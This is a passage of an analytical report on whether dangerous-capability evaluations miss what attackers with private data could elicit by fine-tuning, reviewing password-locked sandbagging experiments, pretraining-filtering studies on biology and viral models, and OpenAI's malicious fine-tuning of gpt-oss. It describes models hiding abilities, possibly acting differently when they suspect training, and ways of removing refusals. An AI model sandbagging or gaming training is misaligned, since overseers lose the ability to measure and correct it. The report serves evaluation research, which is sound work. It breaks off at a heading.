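This comparison comes close to the situation of an evaluator and a state. One party trains the model on mediocre examples, another trains the same model on good ones, and the researcher sees both scores. Here g was positive and did not shrink as the mediocre dataset grew. An evaluator with only the mediocre examples might see the score stop rising and mistake the limit of what those examples could bring out for the limit of the model. Goemans and colleagues accept that elicitation has gone far enough when further effort brings little improvement, but an evaluator could meet that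 condition on a plateau like this one.

Greenblatt and colleagues think a low score on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence of safety than it seems if the model was fine-tuned on an older model's demonstrations. In 2024, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to test it for cyber capabilities and for those related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If Claude 3 Opus had a hidden ability greater than the older model's, the fine-tuned version might not have shown it in full, just as the locked models did not show their full ability after training on Llama 7B's answers.

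That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the evaluation missed, if anything. Nobody had trained Claude 3 Opus to imitate a weaker model, and the older Claude may have been good enough at some of the tasks for its answers to serve as good demonstrations. Anthropic could have settled the matter for one of those tasks by fine-tuning another copy on solutions by human experts and comparing the scores.

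Stopping training early, after the model has begun to try but before it settles into copying mediocre answers, is not much of a substitute for better demonstrations. In further tests with demonstrators of intermediate ability, Greenblatt and colleagues looked for a temporary rise above the score at which training eventually settled. They found one only on MATH with Llama 7B, and it was small. It was slightly smaller still when the model had already learned to imitate the mediocre demonstrator during locking.

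Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment with code critiques shows that a stronger demonstrator is not always a better one. They graded the critiques against GPT-4's explanations, yet the locked model never reached its ceiling when trained on those explanations, no matter how many they used. Training it on critiques from the strong model itself, which had started from the same base model, brought its score very close to the ceiling. The researchers think the locked model could not imitate GPT-4's explanations well.

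Part of this gap may have another cause. A critique counted as valid if its computed similarity to GPT-4's explanation was high enough. The strong model had learned to write critiques partly by reinforcement learning with that same similarity measure as its reward, so it may have picked up habits that the measure favoured as well as a better understanding of faulty code. The locked model would then have learned the same habits from the strong model's answers. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the gap came from these habits.

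A mismatch between demonstrator and learner may also matter for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and often develop their own style. Taylor and colleagues warn that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions could disrupt that style.

### Training on a related task

An evaluator often has demonstrations of some dangerous tasks but not of others. To test whether training carries over, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on 512 demonstrations from one domain and tested the models on the other domains. On MATH, training on algebra alone also recovered the ability in geometry and number problems, and training on one level of difficulty recovered the others. When a model was locked on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of either helped with both. Results on MMLU depended more on the subject.

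Training on one domain usually carried over to the others, even when each domain had its own password. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that these models represent the general idea of a correct answer more prominently than narrower ideas such as a correct answer in biology, so training them to answer one kind of question correctly also affects how they answer other kinds.

The researchers also tested whether the ability would be easier to recover in a domain left out of the locking data, by fine-tuning the locked model on demonstrations from that domain. The lock had spread there anyway, and the model needed about as many demonstrations as in other domains to recover the ability.

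In the larger models, training on one task improved performance on others much less when the hidden ability was narrow. Cedar, which underperformed on many tasks, improved by 17 points on capture-the-flag challenges after training on a single science question. Oak improved by 7 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one of them, but did not improve on capture-the-flag challenges. During the game, the searching team tried to expose Oak's hidden ability with demonstrations of reasoning and coding, saw no change in its capture-the-flag score, and began to conclude, wrongly, that Oak had no hidden ability.

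Having the wrong kind of demonstrations is a more serious problem for an evaluator than having too few. With one capture-the-flag demonstration, the team would have seen a gain of about 35 points. Demonstrations of other tasks produced no gain, and the team had no warning that they were the wrong kind. A state with a few records of an operation that evaluators have never considered could have a similar advantage. The comparison is only partial, because Oak's makers had trained it to underperform on that specific task, and an ordinary model has no such barrier.

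Removing refusals does not solve this either. When the searching team trained the models to comply with harmful requests, refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's performance improved and most scores went down. The same approach had recovered hidden abilities in earlier experiments, including those of Hofstätter and colleagues, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the training sets in those experiments were often much closer to the tests.

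### Rewards when good demonstrations are missing

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on locked models that imitated weak models, ranging from Pythia-7B down to a program that produced words at random. They compared expert iteration, in which the model learns from its own best attempts, with methods that train the model to prefer the better of two of its answers. Expert iteration ran for 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in total.

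Recovery depended on how well the locked model performed before training. On code generation and critiques, expert iteration and repeated training on fresh pairs each recovered most of the ability if the imitated model was good enough to succeed sometimes. Pythia-1B is very poor at mathematics, so a locked model that imitated it found few good solutions to learn from and made less progress on MATH. A model that imitated random words generally had no good solutions to learn from. FAR.AI published a talk on the project, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, in which the speaker says that unlocking won't work very well if the model gives too little signal.

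A few mediocre demonstrations can provide that signal. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few answers from Pythia-7B, then switched to reinforcement learning. The models often reached a high score in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone. They recommend stopping fine-tuning before test scores peak, because the version with the best score is not the one that learns best during reinforcement learning.

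Evaluators who have only weak demonstrations can therefore get past the plateau that Llama 7B's answers produced, as long as they can mark the model's attempts reliably. In the code experiments, the researchers also tried a graded reward based on another model's rating of each program. The model learned faster at first, but its performance later declined because the highest-rated programs were not always correct.

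### How far a locked model resembles a real one

Fine-tuning may undo locks so easily because fine-tuning created them. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million parameters from scratch to apply a sequence of functions to a list of four numbers. Without the password, the models treated half of the 32 possible functions as if they did nothing. Some models learned this lock from the start of training, while others first learned to apply all the functions correctly and were locked afterwards. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent.

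The increase was modest, and all the models eventually recovered. But the task was artificial, and models with billions of parameters might behave differently. The researchers did not repeat the experiment at that scale because of the cost.

The way the researchers hid the ability also made it easier to find. For code generation, MATH and critiques, they trained the locked model to reproduce answers from a version that had already specialised in the task, so good answers were easier to elicit even without the password. The weak model had also learned to imitate good answers, so some of its attempts succeeded and reinforcement learning could reward them. An ordinary model may have acquired an ability only incidentally, from scattered text, and might need many more demonstrations to show it. For this reason, Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about accidental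 failures of elicitation than about sandbagging. The objection about private data concerns accidental failures, so these experiments provide weaker evidence about it.

The speaker in the FAR.AI talk treats the ease of unlocking as a slight reason to worry less about sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues are more cautious, because a model that underperforms to pursue its own goal might resist training in ways that a locked model does not, for example by doing well only where it suspects it is being trained. They also note that all their tests have clear answers. For open-ended work such as research, an evaluator may be unable to produce an excellent demonstration.

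All these experiments test whether fine-tuning can recover an ability the model already has, so they cannot measure what a model would gain from information it has never seen, such as a state's list of unreported software flaws.

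## Experiments that train models on data they had not seen

To measure what new information adds, researchers need a model that lacks it. They usually leave a subject out of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text or other data, and then fine-tune the model on that subject. In the most informative experiments, they also pretrain a second model on the complete collection. Its score shows how well the first model would have done if its pretraining had included the subject.

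Let F be the filtered model's score, A its score after fine-tuning on the missing data, and U the unfiltered model's score. An evaluator with none of the missing data would measure F, while an attacker with all of it would reach A. A − F can therefore serve as an estimate of g, the gain from the attacker's better data. This estimate is probably too high, because a real evaluator usually has some relevant examples.

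Most of these researchers wanted to know how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the filtering of pretraining data, which some developers of open-weight models use to make their models harder to misuse. Their measurements also show how much data a model needs to learn a subject that barely appeared in its pretraining data.

### Language models with a missing subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the full dataset. For another, they removed documents containing several terms linked to dual-use biology, research that could serve medicine or help someone build a weapon. This excluded about 8% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final part.

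They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge about biological weapons. Guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored 53% and the filtered one 40%. But three other models had answered almost a third of the questions correctly from the options alone. With those questions removed, the scores on the remaining 868 were 43% and 35%. Filtering out the documents therefore lowered the score on the stricter test by 8.5 percentage points, a little under half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

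O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 scientific papers about the missing subjects. They report "substantial resistance" through 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models that had learned the subject and were then trained to suppress it. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the biology scores unchanged, so extra training alone did not raise them.

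The papers contained facts rather than worked answers to questions, so a model had to learn the facts and apply them to a test in a different form. An attacker with well-written questions and answers might improve a model more with the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues accept that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

Sources disagree about whether training on 305 million tokens fully restored the lost performance. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe that amount as the most it took to recover it. If so, an attacker with the papers used for training could recover all of it. O'Brien and colleagues, who ran the experiment, claim only that their models resisted training up to that amount. Their account is safer to rely on because the experiment was theirs, and it implies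 that the papers would not be enough and that the experiment cannot show how much more training a full recovery would take.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing, assuming that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. Building the dataset is much more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues note that the makers of WMDP spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Data on truly dangerous subjects could be even harder to collect. A state that has already collected the data for other reasons would avoid most of this expense, but an evaluator would not. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to what a model gains from it.

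An attacker could also use private documents without fine-tuning, by giving a model an archive to consult. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well on biology questions they otherwise lacked the knowledge to answer. Because g is defined with the same prompts and tools for both sides, it does not include this advantage.

### Learning a subject and getting one back

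Researchers can compare missing knowledge with hidden knowledge more directly when the subject is harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) pretrained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters after removing medical text from the data, either by dropping whole documents or by blanking out individual medical tokens.

Removing tokens left the model much less to learn from than removing whole documents. At the largest size, a model trained with the tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. Stray sentences about medicine may have helped their document-filtered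 model in the same way.

They next fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same with a model that had learned medicine normally and then had that knowledge suppressed with a leading method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as the model with suppressed knowledge, and the model trained without medical tokens needed 13 times as many.

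This supports the distinction between bringing out an ability and teaching a new one, but it also shows that the difference in the data needed can be small. A model trained on only passing mentions of a subject may need hardly more data than one that learned it properly and had it suppressed. Commercial models are trained on a large part of the public internet, so for most subjects with any public literature they are probably closer to the document-filtered model than to the one trained on almost no medical text. The evaluator's modest dataset could then be enough to bring out much of the ability. This does not apply to material that exists only in a private archive, because the model has not been trained on even stray sentences about it.

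### Protein models with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues pretrained ESM-2, a protein language model that learns from sequences of amino acids much as other models learn from sequences of words. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Their strictest filter removed viral proteins and their close relatives, which together made up 4.8% of the protein collection.

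In one test, the models ranked mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and hardly changed it on other proteins. The loss was smaller in smaller models because they had learned less about viruses even without filtering.

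Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance at every model size. It used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 315 billion used in pretraining, and cost under $80 in computing. The models became slightly worse at predicting the sequences of other proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain on viruses.

O'Brien and colleagues saw much more resistance. One possible reason is the smaller amount of relevant data. Their fine-tuning text was about 0.06% of the size of their pretraining data, compared with up to about 0.4% for Maiwald and colleagues. The tasks also differ. Training a protein model on protein sequences directly trains the ability being tested, whereas a language model trained on scientific papers is tested on answering questions about them.

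Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models learned faster per step but needed more tokens to catch up, because they started further behind. The tokens needed, as a share of pretraining data, also grew with model size. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with model size for medical text. The two results may be compatible, because Maiwald and colleagues pretrained all their models on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford pretrained larger models on more. The number of tokens needed could therefore have grown with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments too, even as the share fell.

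Another of Maiwald and colleagues' tests more closely resembles the comparison between an evaluator and an attacker. They used three models with 3 billion parameters each: one trained without viral proteins, one whose pretraining included them, and one fine-tuned on them later. They then trained all three on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins and tested them on viral ones.

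The model that had never seen viral proteins improved from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before this training, so data from outside the missing subject helped considerably. But the unfiltered model also improved, to about 0.305, and finished 0.091 ahead. The model that had learned the viral proteins at a later stage finished within 0.003 of the unfiltered model.

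An evaluator with only the non-viral data would have seen the score rise by half and might have concluded, correctly, that the elicitation had worked. But an attacker who also had the viral sequences would have reached a score over 40% higher with the same training. On this scale g was about 0.09, and the gap persisted throughout training. The figure comes from one type of model, with one pretraining run per version, and Maiwald and colleagues stress that their tests measure prediction, not the ability to cause harm.

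### The genome model Evo 2

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA. Its training data left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, because its developers did not want the public model to help anyone design dangerous viruses. In 2025, two teams fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version on some of the missing data.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and kept 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 181 genomes of bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), which Evo 2's developers had not excluded from its training data. They measured perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next letter as a number of equally likely options. A model that guessed at random among DNA's four letters would have a perplexity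 of 4.

| Version of Evo 2 | Median perplexity on the 110 training genomes | Median perplexity on the 12 unseen genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| After fine-tuning on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| After fine-tuning on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model did little better than chance on human viruses. Fine-tuning on them greatly improved its predictions for the genomes in the training set, but much of that improvement was probably memorization. On unseen genomes, perplexity fell by only 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the control, which was trained without human viruses. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant with 12 test genomes.

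In a second test, models predicted which mutations in a protein would help a virus escape antibodies. None of the models had seen the virus. The score was the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so 0.5 is chance.

The original model and the control scored no better than that, and the model trained on human viruses reached 0.59. The new data gave the model a weak version of an ability it had lacked, but it still scored well below EVEscape, a specialised tool for this task, which reached 0.8.

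Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA that Evo 2 reads at once, which may have lowered the scores. Maiwald and colleagues also note that there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so nobody can say what share of the performance lost to filtering fine-tuning restored.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, varied how closely the fine-tuning data was related to the test data. When they trained Evo 2 on other species from the same genus (a group of closely related species), its perplexity on an unseen species soon fell to the same level as on DNA included in pretraining. When they left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of its family, the effect was much weaker. In one family, perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but remained above the level for pretraining DNA. In another, it did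 not improve significantly after 2,000 steps.

The team also tested Evo 2's predictions about mutations. After 2,000 training steps on a broad set of viral sequences, the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That was close to the score of the original ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered viruses from the training data. ESM-2 is a different kind of model, so its score is only a rough guide to what an unfiltered Evo 2 could do.

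Some of this ability may have been present all along. Wei and colleagues trained a simple predictor on Evo 2's internal activity, without fine-tuning Evo 2, and the predictor did about as well as a model trained without filtering. The predictor also learned from several thousand measured mutations, but Evo 2 evidently represented something useful about viruses absent from its training data. A rise in the score may therefore not come entirely from new knowledge, even after careful filtering.

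### Transcripts of solved security challenges

A model that attacks a computer system needs facts and also the skill to try something, read the result and decide what to do next. Transcripts of solved capture-the-flag challenges show these steps in order, and in 2025 researchers began producing these transcripts in bulk for training.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes a system that turns public challenges into working environments, where a model can attempt them and a computer can check the result. The system sets up a challenge in half a second on average, while an expert working by hand may need up to an hour. The trained models' performance depended partly on whether the models that wrote the training transcripts had received hints, how much the environments varied, and how many different models had written the transcripts. Variety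 is therefore part of what makes a dataset good, and an evaluator can add it without access to anything secret.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) trained models on simulated transcripts, without using working environments. Scores on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges rose by up to 11.4 percentage points over the baselines. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3-0324, which were strong at the time but are well behind the frontier in 2026.

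Training on simulated attacks probably helped because the transcripts taught the model how to work through a challenge and it already had much of the necessary security knowledge. If so, the result is closer to the experiments on password-locked models than to those on missing data. It also suggests that a state's records would add less on such challenges than their realism might lead one to expect. Simulated transcripts might be a much poorer substitute on a real network, where a wrong assumption about how a system responds can ruin an attack.

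An attacker can also improve a model without expert demonstrations by using the model's own attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that such methods improved cybersecurity performance by 40% with eight GPU-hours of computing, at a cost of less than $36. An evaluator who leaves out this step could underestimate the model by more than a difference in data alone would cause.

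### Where more data stops helping

Greenblatt and colleagues found that extra demonstrations of an ability a model already has soon stop helping. Teaching a model a subject that was missing from its training takes far more data. The larger protein models kept improving over hundreds of millions of tokens before they caught up with counterparts trained on unfiltered data.

Where the score levels off depends on what the data contains. Evo 2 gained almost nothing on one unseen genus from 2,000 steps of training on more distant relatives, and a longer run on the same sequences would probably not have changed that. The protein model that trained only on non-viral measurements lagged for the same reason. Adding more data that lacks the relevant information can't fill that gap, although up to a point it can help the model make better use of what it already knows.

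In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026), fine-tuning produced larger gains when stronger models wrote the demonstrations and when there were more demonstrations.

An evaluator can check part of this by fine-tuning copies of a model on a quarter, half and all of the evaluator's data. If the score is still rising at the full amount, more data of the same kind would probably raise it further, and an attacker with a larger collection is a serious concern. If the score has levelled off, more data of the same kind is unlikely to help the attacker much. Data of a different kind still could, and the evaluator cannot use these scores to rule that out.

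### Public data in place of private data

In these experiments, the researchers withheld or created data that they could obtain themselves. Where they had an unfiltered model, they also knew what score to expect if the missing data were restored. No such model exists for a state's private archive, unless the state has trained one. The experiments can show that new data sometimes produces a large gain, but the gain from a real archive could be larger or smaller.

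An attacker's gain from private data could be lower than these experiments suggest, because they remove almost everything about a subject. A commercial model that an evaluator tests has normally been trained on the textbooks, papers and public reports, so the private archive adds only what those leave out. Secret records may also repeat much of what is public. In that case, U − F from a filtering experiment measures the value of nearly all the material on a subject, while the attacker has only a small amount that the model hasn't seen.

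The archive may also be small. The papers O'Brien and colleagues used averaged about 6,000 tokens each. A thousand secret reports of that length would total 6 million tokens, about 4% of the size of that collection. That may be too little to teach a model a subject from scratch, but it could be enough to teach a few valuable facts. After fine-tuning on 110 genomes, Evo 2 had learned those genomes far better than it had learned anything general about viruses. An attacker who wants a model to remember a list of unreported software flaws does not need it to generalise, though a searchable copy of the list might work just as well.

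On the other hand, public data may be a poor guide to what the most useful private data can do. Scientific papers leave out failed attempts and the practical details that people learn by doing the work. A state's records might contain both, together with the outcome of each attempt. A multiple-choice test would miss most of the benefit of training on such records, because it measures factual knowledge.

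*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a governance article, similarly argues that because removing data changed what Evo 2 could do, proprietary or state-controlled datasets could change it too. Outsiders cannot easily evaluate such changes.

Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by studying a harmless subject on which an organisation holds extensive private records, such as the repair of one type of industrial machine. They would fine-tune one copy of a current model on the best public material and another on the organisation's records, then test both on faults that engineers had diagnosed. Unlike the filtering experiments, this would start from a model already trained on the public literature, and the difference between the two scores would measure how much the private records added.

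## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned copies of it to be as capable as possible at tasks that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning, and they used it to learn what an attacker could do once anyone could download the weights. They point out that other developers had recently estimated the harm from open-weight models by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That method doesn't measure what a model could do after an attacker retrained it.

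OpenAI had no copy of gpt-oss trained on an attacker's private data, so it could measure the score after its own training but not g, the gain from better data. However, OpenAI tried several kinds of data and training methods, and which of them raised the scores is some evidence of how large g might be.

### The attacker that OpenAI simulated

The simulated attacker has technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. The attacker can collect data on the dangerous subject but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It is reasonable to leave out attackers who could train such a model, since they would have less to gain from downloading gpt-oss.

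Goemans and colleagues expect a moderately resourced state to spend a similar amount on an operation and to have proprietary information as well. OpenAI's simulated attacker has only the data that OpenAI could gather. A large computing budget doesn't do much to make up for the missing data, because fine-tuning can take little compute once the data exists, as it did in the filtering experiments.

OpenAI's training methods were probably better than those of most attackers it was imitating, since it used the same software it uses to train its own reasoning models. The test may therefore overstate what an attacker could achieve with public data. It may also understate what one could achieve with private data, and there is no reason to think these errors cancel out.

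OpenAI judged the results against the High level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has, so g is likely to be negative for a novice working alone. In cybersecurity, they expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. Those attackers are the most likely to have private records, so the objection about private data applies more directly to the cybersecurity tests.

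Novices could still benefit from someone else's private data. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team or a well-resourced actor could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. If they had also trained the model on private data, novices could download abilities that they could not have trained into it themselves.

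### The training data

For biology, Wallace and colleagues combined public question sets, synthetic data and internal datasets, one of which OpenAI had created with outside specialists. They generated the synthetic data with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, and focused it on troubleshooting laboratory procedures, the skill in which gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts. They also trained the model to search the web and to stop refusing.

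For cybersecurity training, OpenAI's researchers used 264 public capture-the-flag challenges, some at high-school or college level and others with no assigned level. They kept professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training.

Wallace and colleagues mostly used reinforcement learning. They tried supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations only briefly, and only in cybersecurity. A data gap can arise in reinforcement learning too, because a state with records of past operations could turn them into practice tasks with known outcomes, while OpenAI had to use exercises designed for competitions.

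### Biology results

Malicious fine-tuning raised the score substantially on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting scores with those of o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They removed o3's refusals but did not fine-tune the open-weight models. The expert scores in the table come mostly from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which gives the official test results for the release.

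| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers | Above the expert score of about 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Troubleshooting published procedures | Below the median expert (42%) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
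| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | Lower | Significantly higher |

The released model scored zero on the long written answers because it refused every question. After training, it exceeded the expert score. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to removing refusals and to the web browser. The biology data must therefore have contributed less, though the paper does not report how much each dataset added.

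OpenAI reasoned that the fine-tuned model was generally weaker than o3, which was below High. This reasoning doesn't account for how far below High o3 was. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's methods, describes o3 as close to High in biology. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except troubleshooting published procedures. With o3 this close to High, even a modest gain from better data could change the conclusion. OpenAI was already treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

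SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. After a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio judged the fine-tuned gpt-oss less reliable than o3 overall.

OpenAI did have some unpublished expert knowledge, but used it for testing rather than training. For the last test in the table, scientists wrote down 52 laboratory procedures that they had used and were not available online, with three questions on each. OpenAI could have estimated directly what such knowledge adds by training a copy of the model on half of the procedures and testing it on the other half, although the estimate would have been rough with so few procedures.

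Wallace and colleagues also tested whether having less biology data in pretraining had weakened gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. After the researchers removed refusals from both models, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that halving. They suggest that an attacker might get no quick benefit from further pretraining on biology.

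That seems right for text similar to what gpt-oss had already learned from, but the evidence is weaker for material that was missing altogether. Wallace and colleagues say that putting back the filtered documents might raise the scores further. The models in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments resisted a good deal of such training, but they were much smaller than gpt-oss.

### What the release adds to existing models

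OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what attackers could already do. Suppose an attacker with dataset D_A can choose between gpt-oss, M, and the best existing open-weight model, M′. The release then adds:

S(M, D_A) − S(M′, D_A)

If the private data raises both models' scores by the same amount, the difference between them doesn't change, so a developer could underestimate both models and still estimate the added risk correctly. However, one model may gain more from the same data than the other.

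OpenAI compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models that it had not fine-tuned. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this understates the other models' worst case, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss advanced capabilities. They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without substantially advancing them. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

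A release that adds little capability can still be unsafe if existing models are already dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach the High threshold even if each went only slightly beyond the last. The resulting capability could also be higher than any developer had measured, because an attacker could fine-tune each new model on private data.

### Security results

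The security training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues gave each model 16 attempts at every challenge and used the results to estimate how often at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. Fine-tuning appeared to slightly raise gpt-oss's score on the professional challenges, but the change was within the margin of error. In the model card, the fine-tuned version scores three percentage points below o3.

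The models also attempted five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must carry out a series of steps. No model completed any of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply some success with hints, whereas the model card reports none. They tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card covers the released one, which may explain the difference.

A score of zero provides little information about the effect of training data. Better data could take a model from failing at the first of five steps to completing four of them, and the model would still score zero. An evaluator would learn more from a test that gave credit for partial progress.

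Removing refusals could not raise the security scores, because gpt-oss never refused these tasks. Web access hardly helped either. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing produced useful information in only 4%. OpenAI blocked sites with solutions to the challenges.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses on long tasks. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, overlooked hints and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on this kind of work, and the researchers were not surprised that more training on security exercises made little difference.

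They also estimated what persistence could achieve. Their formula for the chance of solving a challenge in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α accounts for a model's tendency to fail in the same way each time. If attempts are independent, α is 1, so with a p of 10%, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, the chance is 28%. The researchers estimated from gpt-oss's results that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges.

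That many failures on a live system might alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker might be able to make the attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws. Such an attacker could also add the successful attempts to the training data. A state that began with no useful demonstrations could build a private collection this way, and so could an evaluator with the same budget.

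### Why better demonstrations did not help

To test supervised fine-tuning, Wallace and colleagues ran a precursor of o3 on the high-school and unclassified challenges and trained gpt-oss on its successful attempts. In a second version, they first had gpt-oss rewrite each message in its own words, in case it had trouble learning from another model's style. Neither version improved the results. They also had the model choose among several possible next steps. None of these extra methods added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

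The result is evidence against the idea that an evaluator can always get a higher score by finding better demonstrations. OpenAI's demonstrations were correct, at least in that they reached the hidden string, and they showed a different model managing its time and tools well enough to succeed, which gpt-oss often failed to do. If a model cannot learn those general skills from examples, a secret collection of expert work may do little to make it a more capable attacker.

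But the demonstrations came from a model and were not the kind a state might have. Because OpenAI kept only successful attempts, they covered only challenges that model could already solve, which were probably easier on average than the professional ones in the test. The experiment is therefore closer to Greenblatt and colleagues' training on answers from Llama 7B than to training on an expert's best work. In that case, too, more examples from a limited teacher failed to bring out the full ability. OpenAI's two versions varied only the ease of imitation, not the other three aspects of data quality described earlier (correctness, relevance and amount).

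Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were small and incomplete. They had many cryptography challenges but no examples of real-world zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker does not yet know about. Such examples are the kind of private data that Goemans and colleagues describe in an objection to their own safety case.

Adding zero-days to the training data might not have changed the test scores, because the professional challenges come from public competitions, and knowing about an unreported flaw in some other product would not help solve them. The null result therefore provides almost no evidence about this part of the data gap.

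In other experiments, transcripts of security work raised models' scores. *Cyber-Zero* used simulated transcripts, and a single demonstration was enough for the password-locked model Oak. But Oak had a hidden ability that a demonstration could bring out, whereas OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss at length on related tasks, so examples may have had little ability left to bring out by the time the experiment began.

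If weak general skills held gpt-oss back, the result could change with later models. A model that manages its time and tools well may fail mainly because it lacks specialised knowledge, and private data would then help it more. Open-weight models have been improving at long tasks. Meta reports that Muse Glimmer, a model about a quarter the size of gpt-oss-120b, solves 76% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software tasks, while OpenAI reported 62% for gpt-oss-120b. The comparison is rough, since the companies may have used different tools and public problems can end up in training data.

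An evaluator could test the claim about demonstrations more fairly by paying security experts to solve professional-level challenges outside the test set and record their reasoning. The evaluator could then fine-tune one copy of the model on those records and another on a model's successful attempts. The experts' records would still lack secret knowledge from real operations, but the comparison would show whether the quality of the demonstrator matters for a model like gpt-oss.

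### METR's review

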